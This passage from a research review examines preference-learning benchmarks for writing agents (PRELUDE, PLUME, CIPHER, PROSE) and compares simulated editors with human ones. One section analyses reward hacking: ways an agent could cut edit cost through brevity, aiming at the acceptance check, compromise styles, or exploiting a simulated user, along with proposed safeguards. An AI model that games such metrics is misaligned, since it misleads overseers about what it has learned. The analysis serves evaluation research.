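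The narrow range in PRELUDE helps explain why neither measure did well on its emails, since no measure can correlate strongly when all drafts are about equally good. The new profiles also account for most of the component score's improvement. When the users wrote from scratch but kept their old profiles, its correlation rose only from 0.42 to 0.46. With PLUME's profiles, it rose to 0.73.

PLUME's profiles may not closely resemble real preferences. Few people want an encyclopedia article written as a rhyming screenplay, and GPT-4o plays the user under instructions to "heavily emphasize the provided preferences". An agent that is good at spotting rhymes and semicolons may still miss the subtler habits that distinguish one person's emails from another's.

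### PROSE and what its descriptions are worth

Like CIPHER, PROSE keeps a written description of the user's taste, but it tests the description before storing it.

1. It retrieves up to three relevant earlier texts by the user, merges the preferences stored with them, and writes a draft.
2. It compares the draft with the user's text and changes the description to reduce the difference. Then it writes a new draft from the changed description and compares again, up to five times.
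3. It splits the resulting descriptions into single preferences and has the language model rate how well each one fits the user's earlier texts. It drops preferences with a low average rating.

The second step can catch a description that sounds right but produces the wrong text, and the third is meant to remove preferences that fit only one document, such as "include personal details about characters". Because of all this checking, PROSE used about six times as many tokens as a version that makes a single comparison.

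The researchers tested the agents on PLUME with Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as the underlying models. Each agent saw five texts per user. The table gives the averages over both tasks and all four models. Preference similarity runs from 0 to 4. "Examples" is an agent that puts the user's earlier texts in its prompt without describing the preferences.

| Agent | Preference similarity | Component score |
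|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, one phrase | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| CIPHER, five phrases | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| PROSE, single comparison | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Examples | none | 1.37 |
| PROSE with examples | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| Oracle | 3.87 | 1.83 |

PROSE closed 73% of the gap between no learning and the oracle, compared with about 40% for CIPHER. A version of PROSE that makes only one comparison, which is essentially CIPHER with better prompts, closed 61%. So about two thirds of PROSE's advantage over CIPHER came from better prompts rather than from its new steps. The final filtering step added less than two percentage points.

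The agent that copied examples into its prompt did better than PROSE on average, although PROSE was slightly ahead when both ran on GPT-4o. Examples worked best for strong structural preferences, such as the style of a tweet, and PROSE worked best for tone, such as being sharply critical. Users can also read and correct a description, and it takes up about 90% fewer prompt tokens than examples do.

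Among the agents that write descriptions, preference similarity and component score are only weakly correlated. PROSE and CIPHER have almost the same preference similarity, but their component scores differ by nearly a full point. The agent with examples writes better drafts than either, although it produces no description to rate. The high correlation in PLUME came from agents with perfectly accurate but incomplete descriptions, and it doesn't hold for agents that have to infer the preferences.

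One reason may be that an imprecise description can still be useful. For the tweet style, agents often inferred several related preferences, such as emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags. These don't match the profile's wording, but they push the draft in roughly the right direction. A draft that does well on edit distance or component score is therefore only indirect evidence that the agent has described the user correctly.

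### One model as user and judge

In PLUME, GPT-4o simulates the user and rates both the descriptions and the drafts. If it applies the term "imagery" in an unusual way, this may affect both ratings, and part of the correlation of 0.73 would then come from using the same model for both.

The full results allow a partial test, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also measured the descriptions without a judge. In PLUME, the component score correlated at 0.68 with the BERTScore between the agent's description and the true profile, and at 0.71 with the length of the description alone. Length is a reasonable measure here because a longer subset contains more of the profile. Neither measure involves GPT-4o's opinion of the description, so shared bias between the two ratings can't explain much of the 0.73.

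A simpler reason to expect a high figure is that the component score depends on the draft and the true profile, not on anything the user wrote. If an agent has two of the four preferences in its prompt, its draft will probably show those two and lack the others, and GPT-4o then has to identify which are present. The test is therefore close to a check that language models follow instructions. A high figure is harder to reach with edit distance, which also depends on the wording the user happened to choose.

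GPT-4o doesn't seem to favor its own drafts much, at least when the agents know the profile. The oracle scored 1.69 on summaries with GPT-4o as the writer and 1.75 with the smallest Qwen model. This also suggests that the component score measures writing quality poorly, since one would expect GPT-4o to write better. The judge sees the draft but not the article, so a summary with the right rhymes and semicolons could get full marks even if its facts were wrong.

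The researchers also asked 16 people to compare texts in pairs, with 20 items for each pair of methods, drawn from two summary profiles and two email profiles. PROSE with examples had an average win rate of 69.4% against examples alone and 91.8% against CIPHER. (The paper prints "PLUME+ICL" for the winning method, but PLUME is the benchmark, so the researchers presumably meant PROSE+ICL.) The component scores put these three methods in the same order, so the comparison is useful support for that ranking, but only on these four profiles. The researchers don't report how well the component score correlates with people's ratings, and the participants didn't edit the texts, so the comparison doesn't test edit distance. The researchers call for a full-scale human trial.

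Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) treat the score as established in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They write that the score's designers verified its good correlation with human judgments, which is more than the comparison with 16 people showed. They use PLUME's tasks, profiles and component score, but leave out the simulated user and the inference of preferences. Instead, they make a steering vector for each preference, a pattern that they add to the model's internal activations to push its writing towards a trait such as sarcasm.

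Subbiah and colleagues add a check that the component score lacks. Text that is steered too strongly may show the preference clearly but become repetitive or incoherent, so they have a second judge rate coherence from 0 to 100 and look for settings that average at least 75. They also find that some preferences, such as rhyming and the screenplay style, are much harder to produce with steering vectors than others, such as a formal tone. A low component score can therefore mean that an agent can't write in a style, even when told exactly which style to use.

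### Training on simulated edits

Misra and colleagues kept the edits and the edit-distance cost, and asked how best to train a model on them. Their analysis begins by defining the best agent. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model writes draft $y$ in context $x$, and let $c(x, y)$ be the expected edit cost of that draft. The best agent keeps this cost low without straying too far from the original model, which gives

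$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how close the agent must stay to the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two drafts, with expected costs of 10 and 30 tokens, and $\beta$ is 10. The best agent then writes the lower-cost draft $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as often as the other.

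This definition makes a low edit cost part of being a good agent. The theory can therefore show which kind of training lowers the edit cost, but not that an agent with a low edit cost has learned what the user likes.

Two of the results need assumptions about how users edit. One is the balance equation, where $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is again the probability that the user edits $y$ into $y'$:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

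If the best agent is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, the user must be three times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as to edit $y'$ into $y$. The other assumption is that the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of turning any draft directly into the best text.

Both assumptions simplify the mathematics but are odd descriptions of editing. They imply that someone who turns a paragraph into bullet points would occasionally turn the same bullet points back into the paragraph. And if an editor always keeps a draft's format, as GPT-4o kept the four questions about hot dogs, $\gamma$ is zero for some drafts.

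Under these assumptions, each edit moves the distribution of texts closer to the best agent's, leaving a gap at most $1 - \gamma$ times its previous size. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, at most 75% of the gap remains after one edit and at most 32% after four. The three ways of learning from an edit then have different strengths.

*Imitation* treats the edited text as the right answer. With enough data, its excess cost over the best agent is at most

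$$\epsilon + O\big((1 - \gamma)\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\star)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes and $D$ is the gap between the original model and the best agent. More data doesn't reduce the second term. If users stop halfway, an agent that imitates them learns to write half-finished texts. Imitation is a good choice when users edit thoroughly, or when the original drafts were nearly right.

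*Preference training* relies only on the user preferring the edited text to the draft, so the edited text can still be far from ideal. Every error term in its guarantee shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. But it needs more data if the logged texts don't cover the kinds of drafts the trained agent might write.

*Learning from cost* trains a model to predict how much the user will edit a draft, then trains the agent to write drafts with a low predicted cost. The analysis uses the highest cost consistent with the data, so that the agent doesn't favor drafts whose cost the model has underestimated. This method doesn't rely on either assumption about how users edit. It works best if the original model already writes good drafts fairly often and the cost follows a simple rule.

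Misra and colleagues didn't run the third method because it was hard to implement. They therefore didn't test what happens when an agent is trained directly to keep edit distance low, although such an agent would have the strongest incentive to find shortcuts.

In some training runs, the simulated editor applied only a random part of the profile, to test what happens when users stop halfway. In the tests, it applied the whole profile. The table gives the full results of these runs, again as cost divided by draft length.

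| Agent | Summaries, Qwen edits | Summaries, Llama edits | Emails, Qwen edits | Emails, Llama edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Imitation | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Preference training | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Joint training | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Switching | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

With Qwen as the editor, preference training beat imitation on both tasks, as the theory predicts. The evidence on summaries is weak, because imitation's edit-distance cost varied by 0.19 between runs and its disadvantage disappeared when Llama was the editor. On emails, preference training clearly did better with both editors.

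Joint training was by far the best method for summaries but hardly better than no training for emails. Switching avoids such failures because it can change models during the test, and its selection rule favors models it has seldom tried. Misra and colleagues prefer switching because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method across the four combinations of task and training data. When Qwen did the editing, though, switching's advantage over joint training was negligible, with a worst-case gap of 0.159 against 0.161.

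Apart from imitation on summaries, the agents in this table ranked the same with either editor, so they hadn't just learned Qwen's way of applying a profile. But both editors worked from the same written profiles, so the swap doesn't test how the agents would cope with a user who has different tastes, or with a person.

The costs also leave out the deletions a real user would have to make when a model repeats itself. Preference training and joint training produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, but the researchers cut off the repetition before the simulated editor saw the text.

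Edit distance is the only measure in these experiments, so they can't show directly what the agents learned about the user. The sample drafts, which come from joint training on complete edits, the method with the lowest cost on summaries, give some idea. For one paper abstract, the user wanted an inquisitive style with foreshadowing and emojis, but the agent wrote questions and answers. For another text, the user wanted questions and answers, but the agent wrote ordinary prose. The agent had learned some of the user's styles but not always when to use them.

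## How an agent can lower the cost without learning the preference

Misra and colleagues' joint training showed that the edit-distance cost can fall a lot even when the agent has only patchy knowledge of the user.

### What the cost is made of

Let $p$ be the probability that a draft fails the acceptance check, and let $m$ be the mean edit distance of the drafts that fail. Accepted drafts cost nothing, so the expected cost per round is

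$$\mathbb{E}[c] = p \cdot m.$$

Suppose the simulated editor changes all of agent A's drafts, by an average of 60 tokens each, but only 30% of agent B's drafts, by an average of 200 tokens each. Both agents have an expected cost of 60 tokens a round, or 12,000 over 200 rounds. A person would probably notice the difference, because A's drafts always need small edits, while B's usually need none but sometimes need a rewrite.

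The second factor can be split again. Let $L$ be the mean length of the failed drafts, counting the longer of the draft and its edited version, and let $r$ be their total edit distance divided by their total length. Then $m = L \cdot r$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = p \cdot L \cdot r.$$

An agent that learns the hidden preference profile should lower $p$ and $r$, and also $L$ if the user likes short texts. But each of the three can fall for other reasons, even if the agent isn't designed to exploit the cost. CIPHER, for example, uses the cost only to decide whether to infer a new phrase about the user, so any shortcut it takes is unintended.

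### Shorter drafts

If the editor rewrites everything, $r$ is close to 1 and the cost of a failed draft is roughly its length. Suppose an agent's 220-token summaries always fail, and the editor replaces nearly every token without changing the length, so the cost is about 220 tokens a round. If the agent switches to 110-token summaries in the same wrong style, the cost drops to about 110.

A short draft lowers the edit cost only if the edited text is shorter too. If the user wants 220 tokens however long the draft is, the editor has to add whatever is missing, so the short draft doesn't lower the cost. PRELUDE's editor would struggle to add the missing content without the article. A person would go back to the article, which takes more work than trimming a summary that was too long.

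Shorter drafts probably explain little of CIPHER's success, judging by the token counts that Gao and colleagues report. On emails, the agent that doesn't learn produced 400 tokens a round. The four versions of CIPHER produced 320 to 365, including the phrases they write about the user, so their emails must have been at least 9% shorter. CIPHER-5-MPNET's emails were shorter than those of the oracle agent, which averaged 355 tokens, so it seems to have cut more than the profiles call for. But its cost fell by 68%, far more than its length did. On summaries, CIPHER's drafts probably got longer, since it produced about 360 tokens a round, compared with 220 without learning.

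Length may matter more when comparing CIPHER with competing methods. CIPHER's prompt specifies "a short email", while the prompts for ICL-edit and CoT-edit specify only "an email". ICL-edit-5-MPNET produced 530 tokens a round and had three times the edit-distance cost of CIPHER-5-MPNET. Some of that gap may come from the word "short" rather than from learning from edits.

### Drafts that pass the check

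A draft that passes the acceptance check has zero cost, so small changes in $p$ can change the expected cost a lot. If a failed draft has a cost of 200 tokens, raising the pass rate from 10% to 55% halves the expected cost from 180 tokens to 90, even if the failed drafts are as bad as before.

The check is a single yes/no question about the whole profile. PRELUDE's profile for Wikipedia pages specifies bullet points, parallel structure and brevity. Suppose the editor accepts 10% of prose summaries but 55% of summaries with bullet points, including long ones without parallel structure. An agent that adds bullet points to every Wikipedia summary would then halve its edit cost while ignoring two of the three preferences, so its score would greatly overstate how much it had learned about the user.

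A draft might also pass for reasons unrelated to the profile. Zheng and colleagues' warning that language-model judges favor long answers applies here too, because a language model decides whether to accept the draft. An agent with enough rounds to practice could find other features that make acceptance more likely without improving the text for the user.

CIPHER already favors phrases that lead to accepted drafts, because it stores them again after each acceptance. If it uses two phrases 20 times each, and one leads to 14 accepted drafts and the other to 5, the first gains 14 copies and the second gains 5, so later searches are more likely to find the first. A phrase can gain copies this way even if it describes the user incorrectly.

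Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' rerun of the email task fits this pattern. CIPHER with five phrases reduced the average edit distance from 48 to 13 but raised the component score only from 0.86 to 1.09. The oracle agent scored 1.57 with an average edit distance of 1, so nearly all of its emails must have passed. CIPHER's emails apparently passed quite often too, although they matched the profile much less well. This is inferred from the averages, not measured, and CIPHER's average edit distance had a standard error of about 10.

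### One style for several profiles

An agent that can't tell kinds of email apart could still do well by using a style that roughly suits all of them. PRELUDE's four email profiles make this possible, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that they overlap too much. Emails to friends should be informal, and those about peer reviews should be casual. Networking emails and reports to superiors should both be professional and end politely. Emails to friends should also be short, and reports to superiors should be "straight to the points".

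A brief, friendly, clear email that ends with thanks would go most of the way for all four, although the friends' profile asks for no closing. Suppose such emails always fail for friends but fail only 30% of the time for the other three types, and each failure costs 120 tokens. The expected cost is

$$\frac{1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3}{4} \times 120 = 57$$

tokens a round. PRELUDE's agent without learning had a cost of 156, so a single style would save 63%. These failure rates are invented, but the saving is about as large as the one CIPHER achieved.

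CIPHER's prompts push it towards this kind of style. The prompt GPT-4 receives for inferring a preference from an edit includes the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". The prompt for merging several phrases specifies the "most represented" preferences. Both instructions make CIPHER more likely to lose unusual but important preferences, such as leaving out the closing.

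PRELUDE is supposed to test whether an agent can adapt to the occasion, and an agent that uses one good compromise for every email hasn't done that. Finding out what a user's emails have in common is still useful, and it would be harsh to call it cheating.

### PRELUDE's puzzling email results

The table shows how often the earlier documents CIPHER retrieved came from the right source, and how far the cost fell compared with no learning.

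| CIPHER version | Right source, summaries | Cost reduction, summaries | Right source, emails | Cost reduction, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER-1-MPNET | 82% | 30% | 26% | 65% |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 76% | 32% | 25% | 68% |
| CIPHER-1-BERT | 72% | 22% | 26% | 59% |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 66% | 26% | 27% | 73% |

The emails come in four equally common types, so picking earlier emails at random would give about 25% accuracy. CIPHER apparently did no better than that, yet its cost fell much further on emails than on summaries. The version with the lowest email cost also had the lowest preference accuracy.

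CIPHER may have found a compromise style for emails, so that it didn't need to know which type it was writing. The results of the 2025 rerun, in which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues told the agents each document's source, are consistent with this. CIPHER with five phrases cut the edit cost by 72% on emails, about the same as in the original study, and by 69% on summaries, more than twice the original reduction. Knowing the source thus seems to matter for summaries but hardly at all for emails, although the two studies also used different models.

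The results of Explore-then-exploit and Continual are also good evidence against this reading. Both use a single phrase for every email, and they cut the cost by only 21% and 14%, respectively. Their phrases may have been poor compromises, but if one style were enough, at least one of the two would probably have done better. The link between low cost and low accuracy is also weak, because cost and accuracy both varied widely between runs.

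The retrieval figures are suspicious. MPNET and BERT distinguished news articles from movie reviews well enough, so they should be able to distinguish a Reddit post about a personal problem from notes about scientific papers. Doing only that, and picking at random among the other three types, would find the right source 50% of the time.

The retrieval figures are also hard to reconcile with CIPHER's preference accuracy on emails, which was 36% to 49%. If the retrieved emails were unrelated to the current email's type, the phrases would match the right profile only about 25% of the time, even if they described another type well. A mistake in calculating the retrieval figures would explain both oddities and would mean that CIPHER did adapt to the type of email. Alternatively, the accuracy figures may describe the phrases CIPHER inferred after each edit, not the ones it used for the drafts.

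The email results are therefore too uncertain to show that CIPHER found a shortcut, and they also don't show that it learned when to use each style. Gao and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could check. They could also give CIPHER randomly chosen earlier emails instead of similar ones. If the cost stayed the same, finding similar emails had not helped lower it.

### An agent built on the editor's model

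Even when a draft fails, the editor may leave some sentences alone because they are worded as it would have worded them. Suppose two agents write 200-token emails that miss the same preferences, and fixing the style takes 60 token changes in each. One agent runs on the same model as the editor, so the editor leaves the rest of its email unchanged. The other runs on a different model, and the editor also rewords 40 tokens unrelated to the profile. The first agent's cost is 60 and the second's is 100, although they know equally little about the user.

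Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 for every agent and for the editor, so sharing a model with the editor can't explain why one agent beat another. But it could make all the edit costs too low and favor agents that stay close to GPT-4's usual phrasing.

Misra and colleagues' switch from Qwen to Llama as the editor partly tests whether models edit familiar phrasing less, because the agent was also a Llama model. With the Llama editor, the untrained agent's cost was 10% lower on summaries and 17% lower on emails. This is consistent with models editing familiar phrasing less, but Llama may simply be a lighter editor. Telling these explanations apart would also require an agent built on Qwen. If each agent had a lower cost with the editor from its own family, shared phrasing would be the likely cause.

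The experiment is more informative about whether training had fitted the agents to Qwen's habits. The table shows how much each method reduced the cost relative to the untrained agent with the same editor. Every method trained its agent on edits Qwen made with the whole profile applied.

| Agent | Summaries, Qwen edits | Summaries, Llama edits | Emails, Qwen edits | Emails, Llama edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
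| Imitation | 43% | 42% | 19% | 20% |
| Preference training | −14% | −14% | 34% | 30% |
| Joint training | 78% | 78% | 33% | 43% |
| Switching | 71% | 70% | 18% | 26% |

If the agents had mainly learned the wording Qwen tends to use, their advantage should have shrunk when Llama replaced Qwen. It hardly changed on summaries, and on emails it was larger with Llama in most comparisons. This is good evidence against a shortcut that works only on Qwen, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts that work on both models, such as drafts that fit only the most conspicuous part of a profile.

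### Agents trained against simulated users

No published study appears to have trained a writing agent to exploit an edit-distance benchmark. The nearest evidence comes from agents trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

*LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for a user, reports what it calls user-simulator hacking. The researchers trained one agent with a simulated user at a temperature of 0.1 and another with one at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the first user was much more predictable. The agent trained with it earned higher rewards sooner, but became worse at the tasks themselves as it adapted to that user's quirks. The researchers tested both agents with the model that had played the user in training and with GPT-4.1. They warn that an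 agent can learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favorable replies from a particular simulator.

In a writing benchmark, an agent that has found the simulated editor's weak points could produce the same cost curve as one that learns the preference quickly, with the cost falling early and then staying low. The comparison with writing isn't exact, because a simulated editor doesn't give hints, but it does return a corrected text and a cost every round, which is enough for an agent to adapt to.

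*MIMESIS* (2026) shows that the choice of simulator can affect what agents learn. The researchers trained a simulated user on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Across eight environments, agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, when tested on each of nine user models that neither group had trained with. The result doesn't show whether the agents trained with GPT-5.5 learned to exploit it or just had less useful practice. It also doesn't show how the agents would do with people, because the nine test users were language models.

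*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) draws on earlier work to describe how an agent might come to exploit a simulated user. For instance, the simulated user may go along with the agent's mistakes, and the agent then learns to win approval instead of completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulated user as well, so that it behaves more like real users.

In Misra and colleagues' theory, an agent that takes such a shortcut would be optimal under the objective. Suppose a vague two-line summary has an expected edit cost of 20 tokens and a full, careful one 60, perhaps because the editor has more text to restyle. If the original model is equally likely to write either and $\beta$ is 10, the best agent by their definition writes the vague summary $e^4$ (about 55) times as often as the careful one.

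The requirement to stay close to the original model offers some protection. If that model were 1,000 times less likely to write the vague summary than the careful one, the best agent would still write the vague one about 18 times less often than the careful one. But this only helps against drafts the original model seldom writes, and many shortcuts, such as being brief or adding bullet points, are ordinary. The cautious cost estimate in their method of learning from cost doesn't solve the problem either, because the vague summary really does have a low cost.

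Misra and colleagues' switching agent, which chooses among its models by cost, has the same weakness. If one model had found a shortcut, the agent would favor it, because the selection rule doesn't check why a model's drafts need so little editing.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest precaution is to report the pass rate, the length of the drafts and the mean edit distance of failed drafts alongside the total. This would distinguish the agent that always needs 60 tokens of editing from the one that sometimes needs 200. The oracle agent's figures would also be useful for comparison, since an agent that writes much shorter drafts than the oracle is probably saving tokens in a way the user didn't ask for. But a high pass rate still shows only that the simulated editor accepted the drafts. Removing the acceptance check doesn't help much, because the editor then rewrites drafts that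 were already fine.

Normalized edit distance removes the direct reward for brevity, since a draft that the editor rewrites completely scores 1 at any length, but it creates a small incentive to pad. If the editor changes 60 tokens of a 200-token email, the normalized distance is 0.3. If the agent adds 100 harmless tokens and the editor leaves them in, the distance falls to 0.2.

Misra and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the draft alone, so a longer draft can get a lower ratio even when the editor keeps none of it. If the editor replaces the whole draft with 200 new tokens, the ratio is 2 for a 100-token draft and 1 for a 200-token draft. Their published tables give only this ratio, so it isn't clear whether the trained agents also wrote longer drafts. None of these ratios prevents an agent from aiming at the acceptance check.

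To detect when an agent is relying on a compromise style, researchers could add a baseline that uses the best single style they can find for all documents. Explore-then-exploit is similar, but it is a weak baseline because its style depends on the first five edits. A stronger one would show how much of the reduction in edit distance requires adapting the style to each document. Preference profiles that conflict more would also help, though they might be less realistic.

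Testing with an editor from another model family can expose habits that an agent learned from one simulator. *LOGIGEN* recommends using more varied simulated users in training too, and *MIMESIS* argues that researchers should judge a simulator partly by how well agents trained with it perform with other simulators. If every editor gets the same prompt and profiles, weaknesses in those will carry over even when the model changes. Different language models may also favor the same kind of prose.

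Having people score a sample of the drafts addresses this last problem. It would make sense to start with drafts the simulated editor accepted, because they add nothing to the cost however poor they are, and people only need to rate them. A small sample may not show which agent is better, though. If people approve 75% of one agent's drafts and 60% of another's, with 50 drafts each, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 18 points. With 150 drafts each, it is about 10.

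## Experiments that put people in the simulated editor's place

People can take the simulated editor's place after the agent has finished learning, or from the first round, so that the agent learns from their edits. Starting from the first round is the better test of the simulator's validity because it can show whether an agent that learns well from a simulated editor also learns well from a person. It is also more expensive, and few researchers have tried it.

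### People editing finished drafts

Gao and colleagues had three people edit summaries written by CIPHER-5-MPNET and by the oracle agent. Each person received 20 summaries, mixed so that nobody could tell which agent had written each one. Each summary came with a writing style that the person had to imagine preferring. The instructions were to edit a summary only if it didn't satisfy the style.

The total edit distance, averaged over the three people, was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. The three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's unedited. These percentages fit an even split of ten summaries per agent for each person, which would make them 18 of 30 and 23 of 30. Assuming this split, the table compares the edit distance per summary with the average from PRELUDE's simulation. The paper does not report these figures, which are calculated from the published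 totals.

| Agent | People edit | GPT-4 edits |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 21 | 165 |
| Oracle | 10 | 33 |

The samples aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4's figure for CIPHER covers all 200 rounds, including the early ones, when CIPHER knew little about the user. The paper doesn't specify which rounds the summaries people edited came from. If they came from late rounds, CIPHER had already done most of its learning. With only ten summaries per agent, one or two long rewrites could also shift the average a lot.

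The oracle's figures are easier to compare, because the oracle has the profile from the start and doesn't improve. In the oracle's summaries, people changed less than a third as many tokens as GPT-4 did. So people probably edit more lightly than GPT-4, but perhaps by a factor closer to three than to the eight that CIPHER's figures suggest.

People also seem to accept more drafts than GPT-4 does. They changed 40% of CIPHER's summaries, by an average of 53 tokens each. GPT-4 almost certainly changed more than 40% of CIPHER's drafts, because otherwise its edits would have averaged about 410 tokens each, more than CIPHER's entire output in a typical round.

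CIPHER's summaries needed more editing than the oracle's whether people or GPT-4 edited them, but the gap was only 11 tokens per summary with people, compared with 132 with GPT-4.

The study can't show whether CIPHER saves people any work, because nobody edited drafts by an agent that doesn't learn. CIPHER had also learned from GPT-4's edits rather than the participants', and the participants were applying a prescribed style instead of their own. Misra and colleagues, who use a similar simulated editor, refer readers to Gao and colleagues for its validation. This overstates what the human study established, because it compared two agents rather than human and simulated editors. A direct validation would have people and GPT-4 edit the same drafts.

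In a separate test, seven people from the researchers' personal network compared 15 pairs of summaries from the last 50 rounds. They again had to imagine preferring a given style, and the majority decided each pair. CIPHER won 73.3% (11 of 15) of its comparisons with ICL-edit-5-MPNET, its strongest rival on summaries. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. CIPHER's reported win rate against the oracle is 23.7%, which can't be right if there were 15 pairs, because three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%. Both results agree with the simulation's ranking, but the test measured which text people prefer, not how much they would edit it.

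### The same task with GPT-4o and with people

Gröner and Chiou had agents learn from people's edits as they came in. They first ran their simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user, then repeated it with people to see whether the findings matched. In both experiments, the user edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit a particular audience. Each user kept the same audience throughout, so the agent didn't have to work out which style went with which document. GPT-4o wrote all the drafts, using one of three algorithms.

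- The *baseline* ignores the edits.
- *In-context learning* works like PRELUDE's ICL-edit, but its examples are the user's five latest edits, not those of the most similar documents.
- *Rolling preferences* has GPT-4o infer a list of preferences from each edit and merge it into a running list, which goes into the next prompt.

The simulation had four audiences: young children watching television, high-school students in class, managers and CEOs, and young adults on social media. Each combination of audience and algorithm had three runs of 20 articles, for a total of 720 summaries. GPT-4o checked whether each draft was acceptable before any editing. The researchers measured the similarity between each draft and its edited version with BERTScore. They also calculated normalized edit distance, which agreed almost perfectly with BERTScore (a correlation of −0.99).

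Both learning algorithms beat the baseline after one edit. Neither did significantly better on the last article than on the second, even though in-context learning had five examples by then instead of one.

The benefit also depended on the audience. For managers and CEOs, the baseline did about as well as the learning algorithms, which suggests that GPT-4o's default summaries are already close to what it treats as suitable for a CEO. For the high-school class, in-context learning did worse than rolling preferences.

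Gröner and Chiou gave each person only ten articles because the simulated agents had stopped improving so early. They also reduced the audiences to children and managers. Participants saw the article and its summary, rated how well the summary suited the audience, and edited the summary in a text box.

The researchers recruited 76 adults in the United States, 60 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 16 from a pool of undergraduates. Sixty-four finished. The researchers excluded 18 who had taken less than five minutes, which wasn't enough to read everything, and another 16 who hadn't changed the first summary. They analyzed the remaining 30, of whom nine had the baseline, 13 in-context learning and eight rolling preferences.

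Between the first and the last summary, the similarity between drafts and edited versions didn't improve significantly for the baseline or for in-context learning. It did improve for rolling preferences (p = 0.003), but the researchers hesitate to credit the algorithm. All participants in that group seemed only to cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing, and their responses showed signs of fatigue. Rolling preferences also takes longer per summary because of its extra step. The exclusions removed the most participants from this group, and those who remained may have been the ones who cared least about the task.

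Gröner and Chiou conclude from the human experiment that the two learning algorithms brought no benefit, which contradicts the simulation. Their conclusion is stronger than the data support. With 13 people, a test like theirs would miss a real improvement of half a standard deviation about half the time. Gröner and Chiou also don't report whether people edited drafts from in-context learning less than drafts from the baseline, so a modest benefit remains possible. Still, the simulation showed clear improvements with only 12 runs per algorithm. If the same improvement exists with people, their edits must vary enough to hide it in a group of similar size.

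### What people did to the texts

The simulated and human editors produced quite different texts for children. GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's were also easier to read, scoring 76.8 on the Flesch scale compared with 63.6, and their vocabulary was less varied, partly because longer texts repeat more words. All of these differences were much smaller in the texts for managers.

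The significance tests for these differences treat every text as independent, although only 13 people wrote the 130 human texts for children. The difference in length is so large that this probably doesn't matter much, but a few people with strong habits could account for more of it than the number of texts suggests.

One participant had to adapt a summary about NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool, for children's television. The participant cut it to two sentences, the first of them ungrammatical, and removed the release dates but kept "AI-driven" and the list of file types. From this edit, the rolling preferences agent correctly inferred that the user wanted shorter text and simpler words. But because it treated a quick edit as a complete statement of what the user wanted, it also inferred a preference for a factual tone and no imagery, although the instructions asked for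 something exciting and fun.

Another participant worked differently and rewrote the last summary of the session, which was about Emojli, a chat app that allowed only emojis. The new version had short exclamations, a question to the audience, 13 emojis and a fond farewell to the app. Gröner and Chiou use this example to show that GPT-4o hadn't learned the informal, slightly imperfect style that people use with children.

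They argue that GPT-4o's edits are more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes the preferences behind them easier to infer. That would explain why a single edit was enough in the simulation. People also often settle for the smallest change that makes a summary acceptable. If a person only deletes three sentences, the agent can't infer whether they liked the rest or merely found it acceptable.

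Even a correct inference didn't always help. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the length of either version, and later summaries got no shorter. The inferred preferences also included little about which parts people had removed, or why.

### Limits of the comparison

Both experiments used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a newer model might imitate people better or learn more from their edits. The algorithms were also simpler than the published ones. Neither algorithm looks for similar documents, so the results don't show how well CIPHER would work with people.

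The human editors and GPT-4o worked under different conditions. People could read the article, while GPT-4o revised the summary without it. The researchers told only the people not to take too long over each summary, so some of the difference in effort may come from the instructions. A simulated editor that has to make few, quick changes might edit more like a person, although Gröner and Chiou didn't test this.

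The most questionable choice was excluding the 16 people who left the first summary unchanged. The researchers assumed that the first summary always needed editing because the agent knew nothing about the user yet. But their own simulation suggests that GPT-4o's default summaries already suit managers fairly well, so some of these people may have been satisfied with the draft. In the simulation, GPT-4o's run would stay in the data even if the simulated editor accepted the first summary.

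An analysis in the appendix adds these 16 people back, for a total of 46. Most of the added texts are unedited, which raises the average similarity for every algorithm, especially the baseline and in-context learning. Rolling preferences is again the only algorithm with a significant improvement. The paper reports p = 0.002, but its test statistic, t(14) = 2.24, corresponds to about 0.02, so the improvement is still significant but the evidence is weaker than reported.

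In the restored data, about a third of the 46 people who spent at least five minutes on the task did not edit the first summary. Gröner and Chiou point out that a participant might leave a summary unedited because it was good or because they made little effort.

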